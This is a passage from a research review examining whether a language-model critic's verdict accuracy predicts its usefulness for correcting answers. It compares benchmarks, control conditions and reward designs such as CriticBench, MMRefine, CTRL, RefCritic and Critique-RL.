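They also read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and others criticized the style of correct answers so heavily that the solver made pointless changes, some of which turned right answers wrong. The solver also often made few revisions. When Llama 3.1 8B did revise, the judge still most often picked the original answer at the end.

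### Does CriticBench show that the measures agree?

Lin and colleagues report that models better at answering questions also tend to be better at critiquing and correcting answers, though they add that a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones may be unable to fix the wrong ones. CriticBench improves on the studies above by testing 15 general language models on both critique and correction and having them all review the same answers.

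The published averages, with worked examples in the prompt, give these correlations across models:

| | All 15 models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique score (F1) and accuracy after correction | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy when answering the questions directly and accuracy after correction | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The link between critique and correction depends heavily on GPT-4, which was far ahead of the other models at both. Without GPT-4, the correlation across the remaining 14 models is 0.42, which could plausibly be chance. The ability to answer the questions predicts correction much better than critique does, with or without GPT-4. Lin and colleagues describe the link between answering and correction as not prominent, but their averages suggest that it is the stronger of the two.

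General ability may account for much of the agreement in CriticBench, because the critic is also the solver and a good solver can succeed despite a poor critique.

Some models with similar critique scores had very different correction results. LLaMA-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5 scored 59.92 and 59.88 on critique, but LLaMA's corrections lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, while GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.9. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the lowest critique score of the 15 models but ranked seventh on correction. Its low score suggests that it flagged few answers, in which case it probably left most of the correct ones unchanged.

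Only four models improved on the original answers at all. Those were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Mixtral, an open model.

Lin and colleagues also ran a test with perfect verdicts, in which the models corrected only the wrong answers. Recall is then 100% and the false alarm rate is zero, so the formula becomes p + (1 − p)g, and the repair chance g can be calculated from the measured accuracy. Average accuracy after correction rose from 46.5% to 55.1%, which implies that the models repaired about 13% of the wrong answers. GPT-4 repaired about 51%, and its accuracy after correction rose from 70.0% to 74.8%.

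Better verdicts improved results by 8.6 points on average, mostly by stopping the models from changing right answers to wrong ones. Even with perfect verdicts, the average model could gain only 6.7 points over the original answers. Many of these models are now far behind newer ones, which could gain more.

### Agreement on problems with images

*MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) offers the clearest evidence that the two measures can agree. The researchers gave 800 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them problems with a picture, to 17 models that read both text and images. Each model checked a solution step by step and rewrote it from the first error it found, and GPT-4o sorted the results.

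mRecall is the balanced accuracy of the model's verdicts, and RefScore is the share of wrong solutions that the model fully repairs minus its false alarm rate. RefScore therefore mostly measures correction but also penalizes bad verdicts.

Paik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how much a model gains from reviewing its own answers on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and MathVista. They report a correlation of 0.82 for RefScore. This result does not directly link verdicts to corrections, because RefScore already includes corrections. The published figures give 0.82 with Gemini 1.5 Pro included and 0.91 without it, although the text describes Gemini as an exception, which suggests that it was left out.

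The more relevant test, using the same figures, is the correlation between mRecall and the gain from self-review. It is 0.93 across the eight pairs (four models on two benchmarks). On the problems with images, the four models rank in the same order by mRecall as by gain.

| Problems | Model | mRecall | Change after self-review (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-4o | 93.8 | +1.8 |
| Text only | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.5 | +0.8 |
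| Text only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | +1.0 |
| Text only | Llama 3.2 11B | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| With images | GPT-4o | 84.5 | +0.7 |
| With images | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| With images | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.5 | −1.0 |
| With images | Llama 3.2 11B | 73.6 | −1.1 |

The high correlation is based on small gains. On 500 questions, a gain of 1.8 points is nine answers. The eight cases are also four models tested twice, so they aren't independent, and part of the correlation comes from the text problems having higher values on both measures.

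The link is weaker across all 17 models. The correlation between mRecall and the share of wrong solutions that a model fully repairs is 0.58, so differences in verdict accuracy account for about a third of the variation in repairs. Some of this correlation is built in, because a model cannot repair an error without first detecting it.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, which the average doesn't show. Of two models of similar size, InternVL2.5-8B had an mRecall of 82.2 and fully repaired 5.8% of the wrong solutions. Qwen2-VL-7B had a lower mRecall, 74.1, mainly because it raised false alarms on 32% of the right solutions, but it fully repaired 21.4% of the wrong ones. Because about two thirds of the benchmark's solutions started out wrong, Qwen would have finished with more right solutions than InternVL, 37% to 34%, even if every false alarm from both models had turned a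 right solution into a wrong one. If half the solutions had started out right, the same assumption would put InternVL ahead.

GPT-4o's sorting adds some noise to all these figures, since it agreed with human judgments only 72% of the time.

### Which evidence should count for more?

CriticBench and MMRefine deserve more weight than *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* because they cover 15 and 17 models instead of three, include right answers as well as wrong ones, and have every model review the same solutions. They suggest that verdict accuracy can roughly separate very weak critics from very strong ones, but the correlations of 0.42 and 0.58 are too low for it to be used to choose between two similar critics.

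In both benchmarks, though, each model also writes its own corrections, which probably exaggerates the agreement. The evidence from single answers suggests less agreement and comes from newer systems, including ten agents that failed to repair about half of the errors they exposed. This evidence shows that a right verdict often does not lead to a right answer, but it does not show that verdict accuracy would rank critics wrongly.

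JETTS is the only one of these studies that gives the critiques to separate solvers, and its scoring makes the rankings hard to interpret. A better test would have many critics judge the same answers, pass all their critiques to the same solver, and report recall, false alarms, repairs and spoiled answers for each critic. Researchers could then calculate both measures from the same data and see whether critics with better verdicts also give more useful advice.

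## Does a correction rate measure the critic or the solver?

A correction rate measures the critic and the solver together. If a wrong answer turns right after a critique, the critique may have shown the solver its mistake. But the solver might have succeeded on any second try, or the critic might have solved the problem and given the solver the answer. If the answer stays wrong, the critique may have been poor, or the solver may have ignored good advice. Researchers can separate these cases with control conditions, such as having the solver revise without a critique. The few studies with such controls suggest that a solver often makes much of the same gain without a real critique.

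### Good criticism that the solver ignores

The clearest evidence of wasted criticism comes from *Precise but Uncoupled*, in which Yang and colleagues compare two ways of organizing agents. Both systems worked on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH and used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in every role.

One system is the planner–executor–reviewer pipeline from the first section. When the reviewer rejects an answer, it writes a diagnosis and an instruction for fixing the error. The executor, which writes the answers, receives this advice in a separate part of its prompt and can ignore it.

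In the other system, three agents work on one shared answer through group discussion and must all approve it before submitting. Both systems can submit up to three answers per problem. An evaluator with the answer key marks each one right or wrong and gives a hint after a wrong answer.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the reviews | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall of the reviews | 75.4% | 87.2% |
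| Answer changed after a valid flag (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answer repaired after a valid flag | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answer kept after a false flag | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| First submission right | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was better by precision, since its flags were right far more often, but it also missed more errors. The executor still kept its answer after two thirds of the valid flags, and the pipeline solved fewer problems. In one example, the reviewer wrote out a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

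gpt-oss-120b wrote the reviews in both systems, but 29% of wrong answers were corrected in the group, compared with 5% in the other system. Judged by corrections, its score as a critic would depend on the system around it. The reviews probably differed too, since the two systems used different prompts.

Difficulty doesn't explain the difference in uptake. On the harder problems (levels 6 to 9 of 10), uptake stayed between 32% and 37% in the pipeline and between 93% and 96% in the group.

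Uptake here means only that the final answer changed. Yang and colleagues recounted the changes, treating equivalent answers as the same, and the pipeline's uptake moved only from 33.6% to 34.0%. But a changed answer does not show that the solver understood the criticism. The group's rules also raise uptake, because the agents cannot submit an answer until all three approve it.

The group's readiness to change had a cost. It spoiled 29% of the right answers that its reviews wrongly flagged, compared with 8% in the pipeline. The published rates give the balance for every 100 flags:

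| Per 100 flags | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Right answers spoiled | 1.1 | 10.4 |
| Net gain | 3.3 | 8.0 |

The group came out ahead, but it spoiled more than half as many answers as it repaired.

### Does more uptake lead to more right answers?

A repair requires the solver to change its answer and the new answer to be right, so the repair rate is uptake multiplied by the share of changed answers that are right. When a solver changed its answer after a valid flag, the new answer was right about 15% of the time in the pipeline (5.1 out of 33.6) and about 31% of the time in the group.

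If the pipeline had changed answers as often as the group did, and 15% of its changes had still succeeded, it would have repaired about 14% of the flagged wrong answers, which is only half the group's rate. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as less useful critiques, harder flagged problems, or the group's better way of reaching a new answer.

Yang and colleagues also tried two changes to how the pipeline's executor receives criticism. In one, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging the reviewer's comments. In the other, the comments went directly into the executor's working context, next to the current answer. The planner, the reviewer and the number of attempts stayed the same. "Neglect" in the table is the share of wrong first candidates that the solver left unchanged, whether or not the reviewer flagged them.

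| | Final accuracy | Neglect | Uptake | Repaired after a valid flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgment | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5% or 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Critique in the working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7% or 24.7% | 4.4% |
| Group discussion | 89.2% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 28.6% |

The paper gives two uptake figures for each change, one in the main text and one in an appendix, but all of them are well below the original pipeline's 33.6%.

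Forced acknowledgment backfired. The executor could satisfy the instruction by writing the sentence and then keep its answer, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

Putting the critique in the working context gave the highest accuracy of the three pipelines, even though the solver ignored more criticism than in the original pipeline and repaired slightly fewer flagged answers. Uptake therefore cannot fully explain accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change may have helped earlier in the process, leaving the reviewer fewer errors to flag. The gain is small, about 46 of 4,181 problems, and some of it could be chance.

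More rounds of review before each submission also raised the pipeline's accuracy to 86.3%. But the pipeline then spoiled 18% of the right answers that the reviewer wrongly flagged, up from 8%.

The published figures also suggest that most of the group's lead existed before any review. Review raised the share of right candidates by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 points in the group. The repair and spoiling rates imply that about 36% of the pipeline's first candidates were right, compared with about 59% of the group's. The true gap is probably smaller, because the pipeline's total includes more repeated attempts at problems it had already failed. Even so, attributing the group's whole lead to better use of criticism would overstate the effect of criticism.

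A smaller test with another model weakens the link between uptake and accuracy further. Yang and colleagues ran the same systems with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 835 of the problems:

| Gemma 3 27B | Precision | Uptake | Repaired after a valid flag | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.1% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 65.6% |
| Group discussion | 72.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 58.7% |
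| One agent retrying, no reviewer | – | – | – | 60.5% |

The pipeline again had the more precise reviewer and much lower uptake, but this time it solved more problems than the group. The group did slightly worse than a single agent with no reviewer and made about 19 times as many model calls. A system can therefore act on most of the valid criticism it receives and still get fewer right answers.

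### Corrections that owe little to the critique

The opposite mistake is to credit a critic for a correction that the solver would have made anyway. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, a single gpt-oss-120b agent with no critic got 57.4% of the problems right on its first submission and 78.8% within three. The evaluator did flag its wrong answers and give it hints.

The full pipeline reached 85.2%, 28 points better than a model answering once. The single agent gained 22 of those points by retrying, so only the other 6 can be due to the planner, the reviewer and the roughly eightfold increase in generated text.

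Even within the pipeline, many repairs may not have followed a valid flag. The pipeline repaired 11.0% of all its wrong first candidates, but only 5.1% of the wrong answers the reviewer flagged. Candidates are counted differently in the two figures, so the comparison is rough. If they covered the same answers, the pipeline would have repaired about 29% of the errors the reviewer did not flag. Models can also correct errors they fail to detect when asked for a verdict, as Claude 3 Haiku did in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*.

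The critic can also do the solver's work. This is a particular risk in RealCritic, where the critic writes the correction too. Tang and colleagues tuned the prompt to discourage models from skipping the critique and writing a new solution, and designed a check to run on the critiques afterwards.

Such a check can catch a critic that ignores the solution, but it is much harder to catch one that comments on the solution and then solves the problem separately. In the lawn-mowing example, the critic was right to object to the rounding, but it got its answer from a new method, the combined mowing rate. The critic could have repaired the faulty step by adding 2.5, 2.5 and 5.

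In RealCritic, four of the six models answered more questions correctly on their first attempts than when correcting other models' solutions. These models would have scored higher as critics if they had ignored the solutions and answered the questions themselves, so the score rewards the behavior the check is meant to prevent.

Answer hand-over also occurs when a separate solver writes the correction. If the critique includes the final figure, as in the razor example, the solver may produce the right answer without understanding the error, and the correction rate counts this as a success.

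This is a serious flaw for researchers who want to know how well a critic explains errors. It isn't a problem for a developer who only wants right answers, though it may be cheaper to drop the solver and let the critic answer the questions.

### Controls that isolate the critic

To measure what a critique contributes, researchers need to know how the solver would have done without it. Suppose a solver has 100 wrong answers. It repairs 20 of them by trying again, 30 when told only that the answer is wrong, and 45 when given a full critique. The critic's correction rate is 45%, but only 15 percentage points come from its explanation. Another 10 come from the verdict, and 20 would have come from trying again.

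Each control removes a different part of the critic's help:

| Control | What the solver receives | What the comparison with a full critique measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | The question | The value of the old answer and the critique together |
| Revision without a critique | The question and its old answer | The value of the critique |
| Bare verdict | Also a statement that the answer is wrong | The value of the explanation |
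| Generic hint | Also an instruction to check and redo the work | The value of specific advice |
| Answer alone | The right answer, with no explanation | The value of the explanation beyond the answer |

A solver that retries without a critique should get as much compute as the critique and revision would use. Those take two model calls, so the solver should get two fresh attempts, or more if the critique is long. The researchers then need a rule for choosing among the attempts, such as a majority vote. Counting the solver as successful when any attempt is right would be unfair, because a developer without an answer key could not tell which one to use.

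It also matters whether the solver sees its old answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how much a flawed draft misleads a capable model, using 85 wrong solutions by a small student model, Qwen3-1.7B, to problems that its teacher, Qwen3-4B, could usually solve. The teacher got 82% right when it started from scratch. When it had to continue from a point near the end of the student's solution, it got 29% right, and 35% of its attempts ended in the student's wrong answer.

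The teacher could still spot errors. Another model judged 73% to 81% of the mistakes the teacher listed to be real, and this share stayed about the same even for drafts from which the teacher almost never recovered. Continuing someone else's text differs from revising an answer, but the result suggests that some drafts may be best discarded, and that a fresh attempt may be a tougher control than a revision without a critique.

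Bare verdicts and generic hints also give the solver information. If researchers use the answer key to send "this is wrong" only to wrong answers, the solver gets a perfect critic's verdict. They should also send the message to some right answers, because a solver that gives in to any criticism would look good on the wrong answers but spoil many of the right ones.

Giving every critic the same fixed solver, as Tanveer did, removes differences between solvers, but the results still depend on which solver the researchers choose. A strong solver might repair nearly every error it is told about and a weak one almost none, so either could make a detailed critique look no more useful than a bare verdict. Running each critic with at least two solvers of different strength would show how much the choice of solver matters.

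Even with a fixed solver, a critic that gives away answers would still look best. Researchers can prevent this by filtering the critiques. In some of its experiments, the distillation study dropped any comment that gave away the right answer when the student's solution did not already contain it. Researchers can also have the critic answer the questions directly. If the critic gets as many right on its own as the solver does with its help, the critiques may only be passing on answers.

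### What happened when researchers ran the controls

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested a bare verdict on questions chosen to make lucky retries rare. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding it for right answers. On 29% of the training questions, the trained model still got all four of its attempts wrong. The researchers then had it revise these failed answers with three kinds of feedback:

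| Feedback | Revisions that were right | Questions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by a model | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The share of questions is higher than the share of revisions, probably because the model revised several attempts per question. Subtracting the bare-verdict result leaves about 48 points that the verdict cannot explain, which is the strongest evidence here that the content of a critique can matter.

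The middle row is surprising because the solver only had to copy the answer it was given. It may have ignored that answer and repeated its earlier reasoning. Telling a solver the final answer does not guarantee a correction.

The step-by-step critiques may still have contained much of the solution. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main training runs, and it is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model that revised the answers. Zhang and colleagues' example critique goes through seven steps and ends with a precise calculation. A critic that recalculates each step gives the solver a worked solution in pieces. Testing GPT-4o's own solutions in place of its critiques would show how much of the 48 points came from explaining errors.

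The bare verdict did much better when Zhang and colleagues used the revisions for training. They trained the original model on both its first answers and its revisions, then tested it on eight benchmarks without any critic. Its average accuracy was 44.6% after training with bare verdicts and 47.1% with full critiques, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used only right-or-wrong rewards. Bare verdicts therefore produced about 44% of the gain that full critiques did over that method. The stronger Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% with bare verdicts, 68.3% with full critiques and 64.5% with the best reward-only method, so bare verdicts produced about 41% of the gain.

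Some of the gain also came from how the training used the revisions. Giving extra weight to correct revisions to which the model assigned a low probability added 3.1 points, more than any other change the researchers tested.

The distillation study directly compares critiques with a generic hint. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a student model writes solutions and a teacher guides it word by word. The new method, CriticOPD, adds a critique when the student's solution is wrong. The teacher is given the right answer and lists the errors, each with a quotation and a suggested fix. The student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest using the feedback. It then learns from the rewritten part without the feedback.

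The researchers changed the feedback and measured the trained student's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Feedback during the rewrite | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| Generic hint | 53.1% |
| No critique or rewriting (ordinary distillation) | 50.2% |
| Right answer only | 48.7% |

The generic hint contained only a statement that the solution had errors and an instruction to check the reasoning and redo it. It still produced about two thirds of the gain over ordinary distillation. The critique without the answer was only 0.6 points better than the hint, barely more than the 0.5 points that the researchers treat as normal variation between training runs. With the answer included and three runs averaged, the critique beat the hint by 1.8 points, so specific feedback probably helped a little.

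The hint still benefited from the critic, because the teacher chose where the student would start rewriting. Telling a student to redo its work from just after its last error gives it useful information, even if the hint does not mention where the error was. A student who had to find the right place itself might have done worse, so two thirds could overstate what a student can achieve without a critic.

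Giving the student only the right answer produced worse results than ordinary distillation. The researchers think the student learned to state the answer without a proper derivation. A correction rate would probably have counted these rewrites as successes, since they could reach the right answer by copying it. The researchers saw this danger of answer hand-over only because they later tested the student without the feedback.

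The extra accuracy also depends on how much the student may write. CriticOPD's students wrote about 10,200 tokens per answer, nearly twice as many as students trained by ordinary distillation. When answers over 16,000 tokens counted as wrong, CriticOPD scored 50.3%, the generic hint 50.9% and ordinary distillation 50.0%. The full critique's advantage appeared only with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

These scores measure trained students rather than corrections, so they do not say how often each kind of feedback repaired an answer.

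Bilal and colleagues compared revision with and without a critique. Their method takes a majority vote over eight revised solutions. In each of the four rounds of revision, the model continues or rewrites its solution, criticizes it, and then corrects it. In the control, the model corrected its solution without criticizing it first.

The table compares both versions with a plain majority vote over eight solutions. The averages over the five benchmarks follow from the published scores.

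| | Majority vote only | Revision without critique | Revision with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, average | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH only | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |

Revision without a critique produced about two thirds of the larger model's gain and 70% of the smaller one's. On MATH, where the smaller model improved most, revision without the critique produced 26 of the 29 points.

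The critique's share is uncertain because the averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. The two AIME tests have 30 problems each, so one more right answer raises a test's score by 3.3 points. For the smaller model, three AIME problems account for more than half of the critique's average gain.

Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique helps by giving useful feedback and not just by using more tokens, but their test cannot separate the two effects. As they describe their method, the full version makes 104 model calls per problem, the version without a critique makes 72, and the majority vote makes 8. They acknowledge that their main comparison does not use equal computing budgets.

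They argue that extra samples add little because new solutions mostly repeat old ideas. On AIME 2024, the average number of distinct lines of reasoning rose only from about 1.2 with 2 samples to about 2.5 with 32. So a larger vote plausibly would not catch up, but a majority vote over about 100 solutions would show whether it does.

Put side by side, the controls achieved very different shares of the gain:

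| Study and measure | Control | Share of the gain achieved by the control |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, repairs of repeatedly failed questions | Bare verdict | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy after training | Bare verdict | 41–44% |
| CriticOPD, accuracy after training | Generic hint | 61–67% |
| Bilal and colleagues, majority vote after revision | Revision without critique | 66–70% |

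The share is lowest for questions that the solver had failed four times, where trying again rarely works. It is highest in Bilal and colleagues' experiment, where the solver revised all its answers and served as its own critic, so the critique could not add knowledge that the solver lacked. These differences plausibly explain the pattern, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. A critique is most likely to be worth using when the solver keeps failing and the critic has knowledge that the solver lacks. For easier errors, telling the solver to check its work may achieve most of the same gain.

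## What does a critic learn when trained on each measure?

A critic trained to give correct verdicts becomes a better judge, and in some experiments its advice improves too. A critic trained only on whether the solver succeeds gives more useful advice, but its verdicts improve much less, and it tends to either approve or object too much. The best results so far come from rewarding both correct verdicts and solver success.

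### The rewards

Most of the methods in this section use reinforcement learning. The critic writes many critiques, each one receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded critiques more likely. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example critiques.

The verdict reward is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. If an answer is wrong, a critic that writes "there is a mistake somewhere in the algebra" and ends with "incorrect" earns the full reward.

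The correction reward depends on the answer a solver gives after reading the critique. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Critique-RL* uses a single revision. *RefCritic* has the solver revise eight times and uses the share of revisions that are right.

Correction rewards also differ in how they treat answers that were right to begin with. The *Critique-RL* researchers tried three versions, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, use a fourth:

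| Before → after | Right after revision | Change in correctness | Correction bonus | ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

A critic cannot change whether the first answer was right, so the gaps between rows matter more than the values. In the first two columns, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by 1 and repairing a wrong one raises it by 1, so a critic should learn much the same thing from either reward. With the correction bonus, spoiling lowers the reward by only 0.2. In ReCrit, spoiling lowers it by 1.6 and repairing raises it by 1.1, so a spoiled answer counts about one and a half times as much as a repaired one.

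### Better verdicts without better corrections

*RefCritic* begins by testing supervised fine-tuning alone. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote critiques of solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept about 10,000 with correct verdicts. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on these critiques and tested them on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The solver for each critic was the same model before fine-tuning.

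| Solver | Critic | Verdict accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (14.4% before) | Untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuned | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B (49.2% before) | Untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Fine-tuned | 78.9% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's verdict accuracy by 29 points but its corrections by only half a point. The fine-tuned critic may mainly have learned to reject more answers. Only about 14% of this solver's answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have given about 86% accuracy.

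R1-Qwen, a model trained to reason at length, got about half its answers right, so its 7-point rise is better evidence of improved judgment. Its corrections got slightly worse, but in the paper's main results the fine-tuned critic did slightly better than the untrained one (51.3% against 50.0%). Fine-tuning probably made little difference to corrections.

When the researchers read the critiques, they found correct verdicts that rested on faulty reasoning. The advice often pointed out where an error was without saying how to fix it, or just restated the problem.

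Programming gives a similar result. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL to review code. In the supervised stage, a model that could see the results of running the code wrote critiques, and the critic learned to write the same critiques without seeing those results. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the critic's average F1 over passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6. Always answering "incorrect" would score about 48. But the share of programs that passed after revision was 8.36% with both the untrained and the fine-tuned critic.

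The fine-tuned critic did change the solver's behavior. The solver repaired more programs, 3.52% of all problems instead of 2.30%, but also spoiled more, 3.03% instead of 1.82%, so the two increases cancelled out.

### Rewarding verdicts and corrections together

*RefCritic* then adds reinforcement learning with a double reward:

reward = verdict reward + λ × correction reward

The correction reward is the share of the solver's eight revisions that are right, but the critic earns it only when the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

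| First answer | Critic says "incorrect" | Critic says "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 + share of revisions that are right | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

This design biases the critic slightly toward flagging answers. Suppose the solver would fix half of the errors the critic explains. Flagging a wrong answer then earns 1.5 on average and passing a right one earns 1, so the critic does best by flagging any answer it estimates is less than 60% likely to be right. After a false alarm, the critic gets 0 whether the solver keeps the right answer or changes it to a wrong one.

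Sampling eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained on verdicts alone (λ = 0) for 600 steps and then on both rewards (λ = 1) for another 300. To see what the second reward added, they also trained a critic on verdicts alone in both stages. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B after one round of critique, in which it revised only the answers that the critic rejected.

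| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, first stage only | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward in both stages | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Adding the correction reward raised scores on all three tests by 1.3 to 2.1 points, but the verdict reward alone produced 76% to 86% of the total gain. With R1-Qwen-14B, adding the correction reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% and made almost no difference on the other two tests.

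The critic therefore learned much more from verdicts through reinforcement learning than through imitation. One likely reason is that correct verdicts required more reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The solver sees only the suggestions that follow this reasoning, but better reasoning could produce better suggestions. A simpler explanation is that a critic with better judgment sends back more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which raises accuracy even if its suggestions are useless. The researchers did not test telling the solver only "this is wrong, try again", which would have separated the two explanations.

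The critics also got better at finding the first wrong step, without training on step labels. On ProcessBench, where a separate model read each critique and identified the step the critic had marked as wrong, the average F1 rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for the Qwen critic and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the R1 critic. These scores are for the fully trained critics, so they do not show which reward caused the gains.

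The verdicts were also useful without any revision. A majority vote over 64 answers from R1-Qwen-14B to each AIME 2025 problem scored 62.0%. Discarding the answers that the critic rejected raised this to 67.1% when the critic was trained on verdicts and 68.1% when it was trained on both rewards. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 1-point difference between the two critics is negligible.

### Rewarding corrections alone

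Xie and colleagues took the opposite approach in the reinforcement learning stage of CTRL. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the solver revises its program once. The critic's reward is 1 if the new program passes all its tests, and the verdict is not rewarded directly.

The training compares several critiques of the same program and reinforces those that earned more reward than the group's average. If the solver succeeds after all of them or fails after all of them, the critic learns nothing from that program. This concentrates training on programs where the critique makes a difference, but also means that a perfect diagnosis of an error the solver can't fix earns no more reward than a useless one.

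The results on CodeContests, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the solver, are nearly the reverse of those from fine-tuning:

| Critic | F1 of verdicts | Programs right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 61.2 | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL, fine-tuned only | 68.6 | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
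| GPT-4o | – | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |

The correction reward raised the pass rate by 3.4 points and the verdict score by half a point. More than half of the improvement over the fine-tuned critic came from breaking fewer correct programs. CTRL and GPT-4o led to almost the same number of repairs, but CTRL did better because it broke fewer correct programs.

Xie and colleagues define the last two columns as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the figures are consistent only if they are shares of all problems. On that reading, about 11% of the initially right programs became wrong with the trained critic, and about 38% with the fine-tuned one. These rates are rough because the solver initially had only about 13 of 165 problems right.

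The CTRL critic also helped a stronger solver on the same benchmark, raising GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. It did less well on newer problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o reached 33.4% with CTRL's critiques and 35.4% with those of the untrained Qwen model. When Qwen was the solver, CTRL's critiques raised the pass rate on LiveCodeBench, but they also increased the share of programs that ran out of time from 10.5% to 16.6%.

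*Critique-RL* tracked how a critic's verdicts changed as it trained only on corrections, using Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. When rewarded for a right revised answer or for the change in correctness, the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. With the correction bonus, it repaired more wrong answers but spoiled too many right ones. Under each of the three rewards, its verdicts improved on one group of answers, right or wrong, and got worse on the other.

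The rewards may explain why. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is two-thirds likely to be right, and that the solver corrects 30% of flagged wrong answers, changes 20% of flagged right answers to wrong ones, and keeps any answer the critic approves.

| | Reward for approving | Reward for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Right after revision | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Correction bonus | 0.13 | 0.21 |

A critic that cannot tell the answers apart will approve every time under the first reward and object every time under the second. A critic with good judgment would avoid both extremes, but neither reward directly trains that judgment.

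### Verdicts first, then corrections

*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second adds a reward for a correct revised answer, keeps a smaller verdict reward, and penalizes drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The paper gives the weight of the verdict reward as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results are not sensitive to it.

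The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B as both solver and critic. AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra test, and the CTRL row is for a critic that the *Critique-RL* researchers trained with CTRL's method.

| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
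| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| CTRL (corrections only) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Stage one only (verdicts) | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage two only (both rewards) | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both stages, complete | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

For these small models, training on verdicts alone and training on corrections alone produced almost the same accuracy after revision, but the verdict-trained critic judged answers better, by 9 points on MATH and 6 on AQuA.

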